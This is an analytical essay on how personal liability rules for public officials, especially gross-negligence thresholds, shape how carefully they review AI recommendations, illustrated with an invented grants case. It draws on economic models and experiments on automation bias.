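# Officials' liability for gross negligence and the quality of their review of AI recommendations

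## Who answers when an official approves a wrong AI recommendation

In much of Europe, a public official who causes a loss to public funds may have to repay it personally, but often only if the official acted with intent or with gross negligence, meaning a serious and inexcusable failure of care. Officials now also use software that recommends decisions, so this limit on their liability may affect how carefully they check its recommendations. Suppose an AI system at a regional agency compares a small firm's grant application with the programme's rules and wrongly marks the firm eligible. A grants officer approves the application, and the agency pays out 100,000 euros.

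The deciding factor is what the officer did between receiving the AI recommendation and approving it. The officer may have read the file for half an hour and missed something, or may have just clicked approve without reading it. A rule that makes officers pay damages more readily might get them to read the file, but it might also lead them to conclude that agreeing with the AI is safest.

### Who can claim what from whom

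A citizen harmed by an official's mistake normally seeks compensation from the state. Suppose the wrong payment used up the programme's budget, and an eligible firm further down the list got nothing. If national law gives that firm a claim, the claim is against the agency. In Germany, this rule is in the constitution. Under Article 34 of the Basic Law, in the English text from the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, liability to a third party rests "principally with the state or public body" that employs the official. The state keeps a right of recourse, meaning it can recover the money from the official, in cases of intent or gross negligence.

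In the grants example, there may be no disappointed firm. The agency has lost 100,000 euros, and the officer may owe it that money. This personal debt to the state for a loss of public funds is called administrative liability (in Italian, *responsabilità erariale*). Its size depends on how much the agency can still recover. If the firm repays the grant, the officer may owe little, but if the firm is bankrupt, the officer could be liable for the whole sum.

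Disciplinary and criminal liability are separate from liability for the loss. The agency can reprimand or dismiss an officer for neglecting a duty even when no money is missing, and a prosecutor can bring charges if, say, the firm paid a bribe. So an officer who doesn't have to repay the 100,000 euros could still lose their job. People who say that officials under a generous liability rule have nothing to lose can overlook this.

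In some countries an audit court decides on an official's personal debt. Every state has a body that examines public accounts. Ordinary audits end in a report about an organisation, but an audit court can also try individuals. *Principles of jurisdictional activities of SAIs* (2019), published by INTOSAI, the international organisation of supreme audit institutions (SAIs), lists who may have to appear: managers of public funds, public accountants, elected officials where the law allows it, and anyone who interferes in public management without authority. The court can order repayment of all or part of a loss, or impose a fine, which is a punishment and doesn't depend on whether the loss is repaid. INTOSAI adds that an employer may take the judgment into account later in the person's career, and that other courts may impose different kinds of sanctions for the same irregularity where the law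 permits. Not every country uses an audit court for these claims. Germany, for example, keeps the ordinary courts open to them under Article 34.

### Degrees of fault

The liability threshold is the degree of fault above which an official must pay personally. To illustrate the degrees of fault, suppose the programme is only for firms with fewer than 50 employees, and the applicant had 80.

The officer may not be at fault, even though the money is lost. For example, the firm may have forged its payroll, and the officer may have compared it with a social security register that was out of date.

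Ordinary negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable official would have taken. Here the officer opened the file and read the application form, which listed 45 employees, but did not check the annual accounts, which showed 80. The agency's checklist required officers to compare the two.

In a version of the case with gross negligence, the officer never opened the file. The figure of 80 was on its first page, and that morning a colleague had sent round a warning that the system was misreading staff numbers.

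Intent does not require carelessness. In this case, the officer knew about the 80 employees, approved the grant as a favour to the owner, and counted on the system's mark as an excuse.

Courts measure negligence against a standard of care. An explainer on Mondaq about the general law of negligence describes this standard as objective, meaning that the court considers what a reasonable person of ordinary care and skill would have done in that activity. An official's bad day does not lower the standard.

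The line between ordinary and gross negligence is much harder to draw. In private-law cases about trustees and banks that JD Supra discusses, English judges have called the difference one of degree, not of kind, and one judge admitted that it is not easy to describe with any precision. DWF's *Gross negligence under the CMR* (2026) compares road haulage law across European jurisdictions and finds that the concept varies significantly, although the hauliers all work under the same convention. Neither source deals with public officials, but there is no reason to expect a sharper line for them, and each legal system draws its own, including Italy with its *colpa grave*.

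The examples above also seem too clear-cut. Suppose that no colleague warned the officer, that the figure of 80 was in an annex instead of on the first page, and that the officer had sixty files a day and a system that was right 98 times in 100. The officer still never opened the file. Judges could reasonably differ on whether this was gross or ordinary negligence, and the answer decides whether a gross negligence threshold protects the officer.

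### Oversight, rubber-stamping and automation bias

Human oversight is a person's legal or organisational duty to check an AI system's output and be able to reject it. The EU's AI Act imposes this duty for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller working definition of oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a signature alone does not count as effective oversight.

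To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so creates an illusion of human control. A grants officer is in this position if they see a green tick but cannot open the firm's accounts, or if their supervisor reverses every refusal. Review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome, and uses them.

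Some errors are also invisible to an officer who reviews one file at a time. If the system miscounts seasonal workers, a single file may look normal, and only someone who compares hundreds of files will notice the error. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish correcting single outputs in real time from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and leads to repairs of the system. It would be odd to charge the grants officer with missing a pattern that only systemic oversight could reveal.

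Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without a check that could have revealed an error. An officer who approves a firm without such a check has rubber-stamped the recommendation, whether or not the firm is eligible. The same is true of an officer who reads only the system's own summary when that summary repeats the wrong staff number, because reading it could not have revealed the mistake.

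Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's output, or rely on the absence of a warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes both forms in older research on aviation and monitoring tasks. People make an error of commission when they act on a system's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem that the system fails to flag. The officer who trusts the mark "eligible" over the figure in the accounts makes an error of commission. If the system is also supposed to warn about firms that owe taxes, an officer who takes the absence of a warning as proof that this firm owes none, despite an unpaid tax bill in the file, makes an error of omission.

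An officer may rubber-stamp AI recommendations because of automation bias, or may do so deliberately, knowing that the system errs but deciding that twelve minutes of reading isn't worth the trouble. Liability changes such decisions, but it is much less clear whether it can also change a lapse of attention that the officer never notices.

There is some evidence that both the effort of correcting AI and a favourable view of it make people less likely to correct its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. They were also less likely to correct them when they viewed AI more favourably, which effort does not seem to explain. These results come from labelling data and may not carry over to officials approving public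 spending. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists the causes of automation bias that psychologists suspect: tiredness, conscientiousness, training, screen design, workload, task difficulty, and how far people must answer for the outcome, which is the only one a liability rule directly affects.

### How to tell whether a review is any good

An officer can fail by accepting a wrong recommendation, which researchers call over-reliance, or by rejecting a correct one, which they call under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured at least one of these. An assessment of the officer's review has to count both, since appropriate reliance means both using good advice and resisting bad advice, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains. If only wrong approvals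 counted, an officer who refused every application would appear to make no mistakes, despite turning away every eligible firm.

The agreement rate, the share of cases in which an official follows the system's recommendation, is a poor shortcut for judging the quality of review. Raees and Papangelis found it in eight of the 22 studies and point out that it does not capture whether the reliance was appropriate. An invented example shows how misleading it can be. Suppose the system marks 1,000 firms eligible, 980 of them correctly, and four officers each review all 1,000 files.

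| Officer | Ineligible firms caught (of 20) | Eligible firms refused (of 980) | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks through everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Reads the files, with some mistakes | 15 | 5 | 98% |
| Refuses 20 files on a hunch, all wrongly | 0 | 20 | 98% |
| Never makes a mistake | 20 | 0 | 98% |

An officer who makes no mistakes agrees with the system 98% of the time, and so does an officer who misses every error the system makes and wrongly turns away 20 eligible firms. The agreement rates of an officer who reads the files and one who accepts every recommendation without reading them differ by two percentage points. At 100,000 euros a grant, the first keeps 1.5 million euros from going to ineligible firms, while the second stops none of these payments.

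Even complete agreement with the AI proves little over a short run. If each recommendation has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that 50 are all correct is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. More than a third of officers who review perfectly would therefore have no overrides (decisions that depart from the recommendation) after 50 files. After 500 files the chance is about 1 in 24,000, and complete agreement becomes very hard to explain innocently. This calculation requires knowing the system's error rate.

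For the grants agency, the useful figure is the share of wrong recommendations that officials approved. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams answered questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right. The second figure is low partly because it includes cases in which the AI was also right and could not have misled anyone.

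Experiments can also record a person's answer before the AI gives its advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts outcomes by whether that first answer was right, whether the advice was right, and whether the person then switched. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave a first answer before they saw the advice. The grants officer, however, sees the mark from the start, so nobody knows what the officer would have decided alone. An agency also has to find out which recommendations were wrong. Later audits may expose payments to ineligible firms, but a wrongly refused firm may not challenge the decision. Rechecking a random sample of approvals and refusals would give a fairer count of the errors.

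The third measure is the time an official spends on a file. Approving forty pages in four seconds is strong evidence that the official did not read them, although a longer review of, say, twelve minutes is only weak evidence of reading. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention, but they warn that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias. A liability trial often concerns a single payment, but the court has to establish only what the official checked, without diagnosing a bias, and a log of opened documents may be enough for that.

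Review also takes time. Spending twelve minutes on each of 1,000 files takes 200 hours, which is well worth it if it stops 1.5 million euros in wrong payments. If the grants were 500 euros each, the same 200 hours would stop 7,500 euros, and an agency might reasonably prefer to check a sample. Not reading every file can be good management, provided that the agency made that choice rather than leaving it to the officer's whim.

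### What a higher or lower threshold might do

Suppose first that the threshold is low, so that officers pay for ordinary negligence. The simple prediction is that they stay alert, because an officer who could owe 100,000 euros for skipping the annual accounts has a good reason to read them. Bengio and colleagues also list greater accountability, in the sense of having to justify one's decisions to someone else, as a remedy for automation bias. They draw this from research on older, non-AI systems.

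The opposite prediction is that a low liability threshold makes agreeing with the system more attractive. An officer who wrongly follows the system can point to a tool that the agency bought and told staff to use, while one who wrongly overrides it has no such excuse. If courts and superiors see it that way, officers have a reason to agree even when they have doubts. That would be a defensive decision, a choice that protects the decision-maker from blame although another option looks better for the public. Defensive officers might instead refuse every doubtful firm, since a wrong refusal costs the agency no money that day. Laux and Ruschemeier write that such overcorrection leaves the organisation to bear the consequences of the errors and may deprive the people concerned of something they had a right to.

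If officials are liable only for gross negligence, an officer who suspects that the system has miscounted seasonal workers can override it without being personally liable for an honest mistake. This is a good reason for a high threshold where fear of liability kept officers from using their judgment. But the threshold may also protect an officer who approves a recommendation without opening the file. If courts treat that as ordinary negligence, officers lose the financial reason to check. If courts treat it as gross negligence, officers still have to review the file but are protected if they then make an honest mistake.

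Officers can end up agreeing with the system nearly every time either because a low liability threshold makes them afraid to override it or because a high one leaves them indifferent. If fear was the problem, raising the threshold should lead to more overrides, and officers should catch more of the 20 ineligible firms. If the financial risk kept officers reading, raising the threshold should lead them to spend less time on each file and let more of those firms through. An agency could have officers of both kinds, in which case the average might hardly change.

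## What economic models predict about liability and review effort

Economic models of liability assume that an officer weighs the time needed to check a file against the damages they may have to pay later if they don't check it, and chooses the smaller burden. Nobody at a grants agency literally does this calculation, but working through it shows which facts matter and how much.

### The grants officer's sum

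Suppose the grants agency uses a worse system than before, which wrongly marks a firm eligible in 5% of files. Each wrong approval costs the agency 100,000 euros. Most losses never lead to a claim against anyone, so suppose also that the state pursues the officer in 2% of harmful cases. All these numbers are invented.

The officer can sign without looking. They can also spend 5 euros' worth of time on a quick comparison of the application with the file. This catches the third of errors that are plain on the file, and it is enough to avoid a finding of gross negligence. A full review takes 50 euros' worth of time, catches every error and meets the standard of ordinary care. An officer who falls below the legal standard repays whatever losses the required check would have prevented. The officer's expected costs per file, in euros, are then:

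| What the officer does | Liable for ordinary negligence | Liable for gross negligence | Liable for intent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 33 | 0 |
| Quick check | 72 | 5 | 5 |
| Full review | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Cheapest choice | Full review | Quick check | No check |

If officers are liable for ordinary negligence, one who never checks the file has a 5% chance of approving a wrong payment and then a 2% chance of having to repay 100,000 euros, so expected damages are 100 euros a file. The quick check removes a third of the errors, which lowers expected damages to 67 euros, and the 5 euros of time bring the total to 72. The full review costs 50 euros and leaves nothing to repay, so the officer chooses it.

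Under a gross negligence threshold, an officer who never checks the AI's recommendations is liable only for plain errors that a quick check would have caught. These make up a third of the total, so the officer's expected liability is 33 euros. A quick check costs 5 euros and removes that risk entirely, while a full review would cost the officer another 45 euros for no personal benefit. If officers are liable only for intent, an honest officer owes nothing, so even the quick check has no personal benefit.

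The agency would want a full review every time, because replacing the quick check with a full review costs 45 euros and prevents 3,333 euros of expected losses. But the officer faces only 2% of those losses even under the strictest rule in the table, so small changes in the legal terms can change what the officer does.

The middle column also assumes that courts treat signing without looking as gross negligence. If they don't, the 33 becomes 0 and the officer stops checking. If courts instead hold a grossly negligent officer liable for every loss, including those a quick check would have missed, the 33 becomes 100 and the officer still does the quick check.

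### Caps, rare lawsuits and insurance

Suppose that the law caps damages at 30% of the loss, the percentage in Italy's 2026 reform, or that the state pursues officers less often.

| Chance of pursuit and damages | Ordinary negligence: none / quick / full | Choice | Gross negligence: none / quick / full | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, whole loss | 100 / 72 / 50 | Full | 33 / 5 / 50 | Quick |
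| 2%, capped at 30% | 30 / 25 / 50 | Quick | 10 / 5 / 50 | Quick |
| 0.5%, whole loss | 25 / 22 / 50 | Quick | 8 / 5 / 50 | Quick |
| 0.2%, whole loss | 10 / 12 / 50 | None | 3 / 5 / 50 | None |
| 0.5%, capped at 30% | 8 / 10 / 50 | None | 3 / 5 / 50 | None |

The cap alone ends full reviews under ordinary negligence, but it doesn't end quick checks under either rule. A cap combined with rare lawsuits ends both kinds of review, because the two reductions in expected liability multiply.

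With uncapped damages, the officer gives up the quick check under both rules when the chance of pursuit falls below 0.3%, because the check saves the officer the same amount either way. At a 2% chance of pursuit, it cuts expected damages from 100 to 67 euros under ordinary negligence and from 33 to 0 under gross negligence. In this example, raising the threshold to gross negligence therefore sacrifices the full review without weakening the incentive for the quick check. This result depends entirely on courts requiring the quick check.

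An officer's wealth also limits how much they can pay. Economists call it a judgment-proof problem when someone cannot pay for all the harm they cause, and *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) restates the standard result that such people take too little care. If the grants officer could never pay more than 30,000 euros, a legal cap at that amount would not change the most they could pay.

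Insurance also weakens the incentive to check. If a policy pays 90% of any damages, an officer facing a 2% chance of pursuit has the same personal expected damages as in the 0.2% row, and stops checking under both rules. Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*, distinguished insurers that have information about their customers' behaviour from insurers that don't. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* makes the same distinction and examines whether insurers can link premiums to care. An insurer that could see which files an officer opened might add 30 euros to the premium for every unread approval, which would restore the incentive to check. A flat yearly premium can't do this, and neither can a premium the employer pays. This matters for countries that require officials to insure themselves, as Italy now does.

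In this example, officers who do the full review never owe anything, so they would want insurance only if they feared that a court might find them negligent anyway.

### What else the officer has at stake

A 2% chance of owing 100,000 euros is an expected cost of 2,000 euros per wrong approval, which isn't large compared with what a career is worth. An officer who faces no liability may still dislike approving wrong payments, out of conscience or fear of a reprimand. The quick check becomes worthwhile once the officer minds a wrong approval as much as losing 300 euros. At 1,350 euros, the officer does the full review under every rule in the table.

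*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a decision-maker who can pay to check whether an AI's output is reliable, and who loses reputation if a risky choice does harm, regardless of who pays the damages. In this model, making the AI's user liable is desirable only if it gets the user to check. This result applies fairly well to officials. If the threat of damages never leads them to check AI recommendations, it exposes them to financial risk without reducing the errors that affect the public.

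The figure of 50 euros for a full review doesn't fit a salaried officer well, because the agency pays for the officer's time. The officer bears only the effort, the backlog and the manager's complaint about slow work. If the agency counts careful reading as work done, that burden could be close to zero, and the officer would read properly even under a rule that imposes liability only for intent. If the agency demands sixty decisions a day, the burden could easily be equivalent to more than 72 euros, and then even liability for ordinary negligence would produce only quick checks. I suspect that workload explains more of the variation between real offices than the liability threshold does, though the models can't show whether this is true.

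The calculation also assumes that the officer is risk-neutral, so a 2% chance of losing 100,000 euros feels no worse than a certain loss of 2,000. Most people on a civil servant's salary would find the 2% chance worse. Their fear makes liability a stronger reason than the table suggests both to read the file and to avoid the job. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) separates the effect of liability on how carefully people act from its effect on whether they act at all, and a frightened officer may leave the application undecided.

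### Officials who trust the system too much

The discussion so far has assumed that the officer knows the system's true error rate. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, a manufacturer chooses how accurate to make an AI and sells it to a user, who may overestimate its accuracy. The AI predicts one thing, such as whether a patient has cancer, and the user can make an effort to find out another, such as whether the patient would benefit from treatment. The risky decision goes ahead if the prediction supports it and the user has found no reason to stop. If it goes ahead and the prediction was wrong, a third party suffers harm.

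The user keeps making an effort until a little more of it costs as much as it saves:

α × (1 − q̃) × (1 − v) × c = marginal cost of effort

Here α is the user's share of liability, q̃ is the accuracy the user believes the AI to have, 1 − v is the chance that there is a reason to stop, and c is the harm. Users therefore make less effort when they bear a smaller share of the damages or believe the AI is more accurate. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, a user who bears all the damages but believes it errs in 1% makes as little effort as a user who knows the true error rate but bears only a fifth of the damages.

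The same mistake changes the results in the grants table. Under ordinary negligence, an officer who puts the error rate at 1% expects to pay 20 euros with no check, 18 with a quick check and 50 with a full review, and so moves down to the quick check. Under gross negligence, the officer still chooses the quick check, but by a small margin (5 euros, against 7 for no check). At a believed error rate of 0.5%, the officer checks nothing under either rule. Higher damages could offset some of this overconfidence, but telling officers the system's real error rate would cost much less.

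Officials also check less when the AI really does improve, and De Chiara and colleagues find that better technology can end supervision that was still worth having. In the grants example, if the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, officers liable for ordinary negligence switch from full reviews to quick checks. They used to catch every error, but now they miss two-thirds of them, which costs the agency an expected 667 euros per file. Officers liable for gross negligence do quick checks at both error rates, so the better system reduces the agency's losses.

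Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, prove in an earlier version of the model that a user never makes any effort if the manufacturer bears all the liability. The risky decision brings the user a gain and the manufacturer is liable for the harm, so effort could only reveal a reason to forgo the gain. The later version has the same result, which resembles the zero in the intent-only column.

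Unlike a grants officer, the user in Obidzinski and Oytana's model buys the AI and would pay less for a worse one. An informed user's liability therefore affects the manufacturer through the price, which is why they find that a user who judges the AI correctly should bear all the liability. In their model, if the user overestimates the AI, shifting part of the liability to the manufacturer can help, because the manufacturer would otherwise profit from the user's mistake. When the law reduces a grants officer's share of the loss, the agency bears the rest, and this loss affects the manufacturer only if the agency has a good contract or buys elsewhere next time. So the result about effort applies to officials much better than the results about who should be liable.

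Obidzinski and Oytana assume that effort is an unobservable thought process, so courts can't apply a negligence standard to it. In their model, the user pays a fixed share of the harm regardless of fault, whereas officials pay only if they were at fault. De Chiara and colleagues do consider a rule under which the decision-maker escapes liability by supervising the AI, but note that it may require a lot of verifiable information. An agency's log can show that the officer opened the annual accounts, but not that the officer compared 80 employees with the limit of 50. If courts rely on such logs, officers have more reason to open documents than to think about them.

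Liability can also have little effect on people who don't know that their attention wanders. In their 2024 model, Obidzinski and Oytana assume that users pay less attention as an AI handles more situations alone, and that only some users are aware of this. Those who are aware make more effort when their share of liability rises. The others don't consider the harm their inattention could cause, so increasing their share does little to change their effort.

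### When overriding costs more than following

All of this concerns whether the officer finds the error. An officer who thinks they have found one still has to decide whether to override the system, knowing that if they override it and are wrong, they will have no excuse.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who chooses between a safe and a risky option, using some private information and an algorithm's recommendation. A mistake is worse for the decision-maker if it went against the recommendation. This may be because it leads to audits, lawsuits and public criticism, or because the decision-maker feels a loss more sharply when the recommended option would have avoided it.

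The same model applies to grants, with approval as the risky option. Suppose that wrongly approving a firm and wrongly refusing one are equally bad for the officer. The officer then refuses when the chance that the firm is ineligible exceeds 50%. Now suppose that the system marks the firm eligible, and that an added penalty makes a mistaken override twice as bad for the officer as an ordinary mistake. In McLaughlin and Spiess's formula, the cut-off rises to two-thirds, so an officer who has read the file and thinks the firm 60% likely to be ineligible still approves the grant. As the penalty grows, the cut-off approaches 100%.

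More liability can raise officials' agreement with the system, but only if it falls mainly on overrides because judges and superiors accept following the system as an excuse. If the law doubles the penalty for every mistake, including mistakes made by following the system, the cut-off for overriding a recommendation doesn't move. A gross negligence threshold reduces the pressure to agree by protecting honest overrides. Refusing to accept an unread recommendation as an excuse also reduces it.

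The effect probably also depends on what the system recommends. McLaughlin and Spiess expect institutions to punish a risky choice against safe advice more than a safe choice against risky advice, since doctors are rarely sued for ordering an unnecessary test. Albright's work on bail decisions in Kentucky is relevant to this asymmetry. If an officer at the grants agency wrongly approves a firm despite a warning, the records show both the lost 100,000 euros and the ignored warning. More liability should therefore make officers follow warnings more often. Its effect on files marked eligible could go either way, because officers would fear making a wrong payment but could also use the system's recommendation as an excuse.

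McLaughlin and Spiess prove that recommendations can make a person's decisions worse than having none. They suggest that the algorithm withhold its recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. A grants system could leave doubtful files unmarked, so the officer would have no recommendation to go against or use as an excuse.

Their decision-maker gets private information without effort, whereas a grants officer has to read for it. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, learning takes effort, but a fixed rule turns what the user learns into a decision. An official has to both find the information and decide how to act on it, and these difficulties reinforce each other. If officers expect to sign whenever their doubts stay below two-thirds, they have less reason to spend half an hour looking for doubts.

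### Standards that nobody can pin down

Real officers don't know exactly which check would satisfy a court, as the officer in the table did, because the line between ordinary and gross negligence is vague. Craswell and Calfee's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) shows that this kind of uncertainty encourages too little care, because a careless officer may escape liability. It also encourages too much, because extra care lowers the chance of being held liable at all.

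They write the balance of the two as

(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L

where L is the expected loss from the person's conduct, L′ is how fast that loss grows as the conduct gets riskier, F is the chance of being held liable and F′ is how fast that chance grows. They evaluate the expression at the socially best level of care. If it is positive, people take too little care, and if it is negative they take too much. Excess caution is therefore likely when the sum at stake is large and when a little more care makes a big difference to how the court will see the case.

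Suppose 1% of files contain forged payrolls that no review could detect. With a 2% chance of pursuit, an officer who was always held liable would expect to pay 20 euros in damages per file. If a court would blame the officer only half of the time after a full review, the expected damages would be 10 euros. A colleague's signature takes 6 euros' worth of time and catches no forgeries, but it cuts the chance of blame to 10% and the expected damages to 2 euros. The officer therefore saves 8 euros in expected damages by spending 6 euros' worth of time on a signature that does not benefit the public.

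Uncertainty leads officers to take too much care only if the court charges them for the whole loss. If they owe only the part that proper care would have prevented, they owe nothing for a forged payroll that a proper check would have missed, and an extra signature does not reduce their liability. Craswell and Calfee show that under this narrower rule uncertainty can lead to too little care but never to too much. An audit court that held officers liable only for payments a proper check would have stopped would remove one cause of defensive paperwork.

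The same analysis provides an argument for caps. Craswell and Calfee find that where charging the whole loss would make people too cautious, the best level of damages may be below the loss. In the grants table, by contrast, a cap stopped full reviews that were well worth doing. Whether a cap is a good idea depends on whether officers are over-checking or barely looking, and the formula can't be used to determine which is true of any actual office.

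Raising the threshold should also change officers' behaviour by less than it changes the legal standard. Craswell and Calfee find that when a vague standard becomes more lenient, people become less careful, but generally by a smaller amount. If courts charge the whole loss, this result requires a further condition on how the uncertainty is distributed. An officer unsure where gross negligence begins may do more than the 5-euro check to be safe. Their model concerns risk-neutral businesses that profit from taking risks, like a railway that saves money on spark prevention. A salaried officer gains only some time from carelessness and fears a large debt, so excess caution is probably a bigger danger for officials than for railways.

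### Software that decides when officers look

An AI recommendation also affects which files officers open. In *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025), the provider of an algorithm sees a detailed risk score for each case and chooses what to tell a human, who decides whether to open a review. The two share the losses from errors. Because starting a review takes effort, the provider does best by designing its advice around the point at which the human starts or stops reviewing. It may give the same advice for cases that call for different decisions, and the human may review the wrong cases.

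The grants figures can show why this happens. Suppose that, of 1,000 files marked eligible, 900 each have a 0.5% chance of error and 100 each have a 5% chance, for 9.5 expected errors in total. If the system marks the two groups separately, officers liable for ordinary negligence skip the 900 and fully review the 100. They catch 5 errors, and their time costs 5,000 euros. If the system marks all 1,000 files simply "eligible", the average risk is just under 1%, and the officers quickly check each one. This also costs 5,000 euros but catches only about 3 errors, so the agency does better with separate marks.

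Under gross negligence the agency's preference reverses, and it now prefers to show officers a single mark. Officers who see separate marks quickly check only the 100 risky files and catch fewer than 2 errors, while those who see a single mark quickly check every file and catch about 3. The extra checking costs 4,500 euros and saves about 150,000, so the agency has a reason to hide the detailed scores from its staff. This fits Yang's finding that shifting liability towards the decision-maker reduces such distortions. Yang also shows that the human and the algorithm together can do worse than the better of the two alone, even when the human makes no psychological errors.

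In Yang's model, the human rather than the provider pays for the review. A public agency pays both its officers' wages and most of the losses, so it has less reason than Yang's provider to trigger reviews that aren't worth the time. An outside vendor that sets the cut-offs but pays neither the wages nor the losses might choose them for reasons that have little to do with either.

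## Experiments on deference to wrong recommendations and on accountability

The economic models assume that people check more carefully when they have more to lose from a mistake. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested a similar idea by giving people an automated aid that is sometimes wrong, telling some of them that they will have to justify their decisions, and counting the errors. In a laboratory, this accountability usually means a talk with the experimenter, with no risk of financial liability.

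### How often people follow wrong advice

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the best-known early experiment, in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. The students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always correct. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

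Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Across all 100 events, students with the aid still did better, responding correctly about 89 times on average, compared with 84 for students without it. A reviewer can therefore defer far too much to a system and still do better than without one.

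Overconfidence in the aid explains less of this than Obidzinski and Oytana's model would suggest. The students thought that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. The more often students thought the aid erred, the fewer wrong instructions they followed (a correlation of −0.44). Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong instructions, and this correlation was stronger (0.66). However, they answered the question about responsibility after the flights, so some may have followed the aid out of habit and only then decided that it had been in charge.

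These experiments are old. The aid was a simple alarm, and the students had several tasks at once and ten seconds to react to a gauge. A grants officer has one file and can usually take a few more minutes over it. Recent experiments with AI and trained professionals are closer to the officer's situation.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their estimates overall. But experts gave up their own correct assessment because of a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

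The students' 65% and the pathologists' 7% measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Skitka's figure is the share of wrong instructions that the students followed. The pathologists' figure covers only cases in which the expert was right alone and then switched to the AI's wrong estimate. It leaves out wrong AI estimates that the expert accepted but would have got wrong anyway, although a grants agency loses 100,000 euros in those cases too.

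The pathologists also worked on half of the images under a time limit. This didn't make them abandon correct assessments more often, but the resulting errors were larger, because they leaned more heavily on the AI. Researchers often measure such leaning as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 10/20, or 0.5. Earlier research cited by Rosbach and colleagues found that people generally move only about 30% of the way towards advice, although moving half-way would be reasonable when the advice is good and independent of their own estimate. In Rosbach and colleagues' own statistical analysis, the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's first one, and for more under time pressure. Experts with more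 experience and more confidence in their unaided work relied on the AI less. An officer deciding how much of a firm's spending qualifies for a grant could move towards the AI's figure in the same way, though a yes-or-no decision on eligibility has no half-way point.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) is one of the few studies that compare people from a disciplined public institution with the general public. Cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public did an identification task with AI advice. The comparison uses only easy trials on which the advice was wrong, where following it probably meant deferring to the AI rather than being confused. The cadets followed the wrong advice in an estimated 8.3% of these trials and the public in 18.2%. Background in AI, beliefs about AI and accuracy in practice rounds had no clear effect. The cadets' habit of answering to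 superiors may explain the difference, but so may the way the academy selects and trains them, and the comparison cannot separate these causes.

The rate at which people defer to wrong AI recommendations varies from one job to another, so a rate measured in one agency is a poor guide to the rate in another. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed research on people who analyse data with AI help. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not, and the evidence of bias was weaker or absent when experts worked on realistic tasks. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

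### Advice that people already agree with

Few of these experiments involve public officials. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat's *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* builds on their earlier survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants in those experiments saw a prediction about a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

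The two researchers concluded that there was no automation bias, but they tested whether people defer to a machine more than to a person. Someone who defers to both equally would show no bias on this test, even if they approved every recommendation without proper review. An example is a grants officer who used to sign whatever a colleague recommended and now signs whatever the AI recommends.

A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. It did not appear when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. These civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities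 had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made them more cautious. That is plausible, but nobody had tested the same civil servants before the scandal. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat have since designed a version that makes randomly selected participants accountable before they decide, to test whether this weakens selective adherence.

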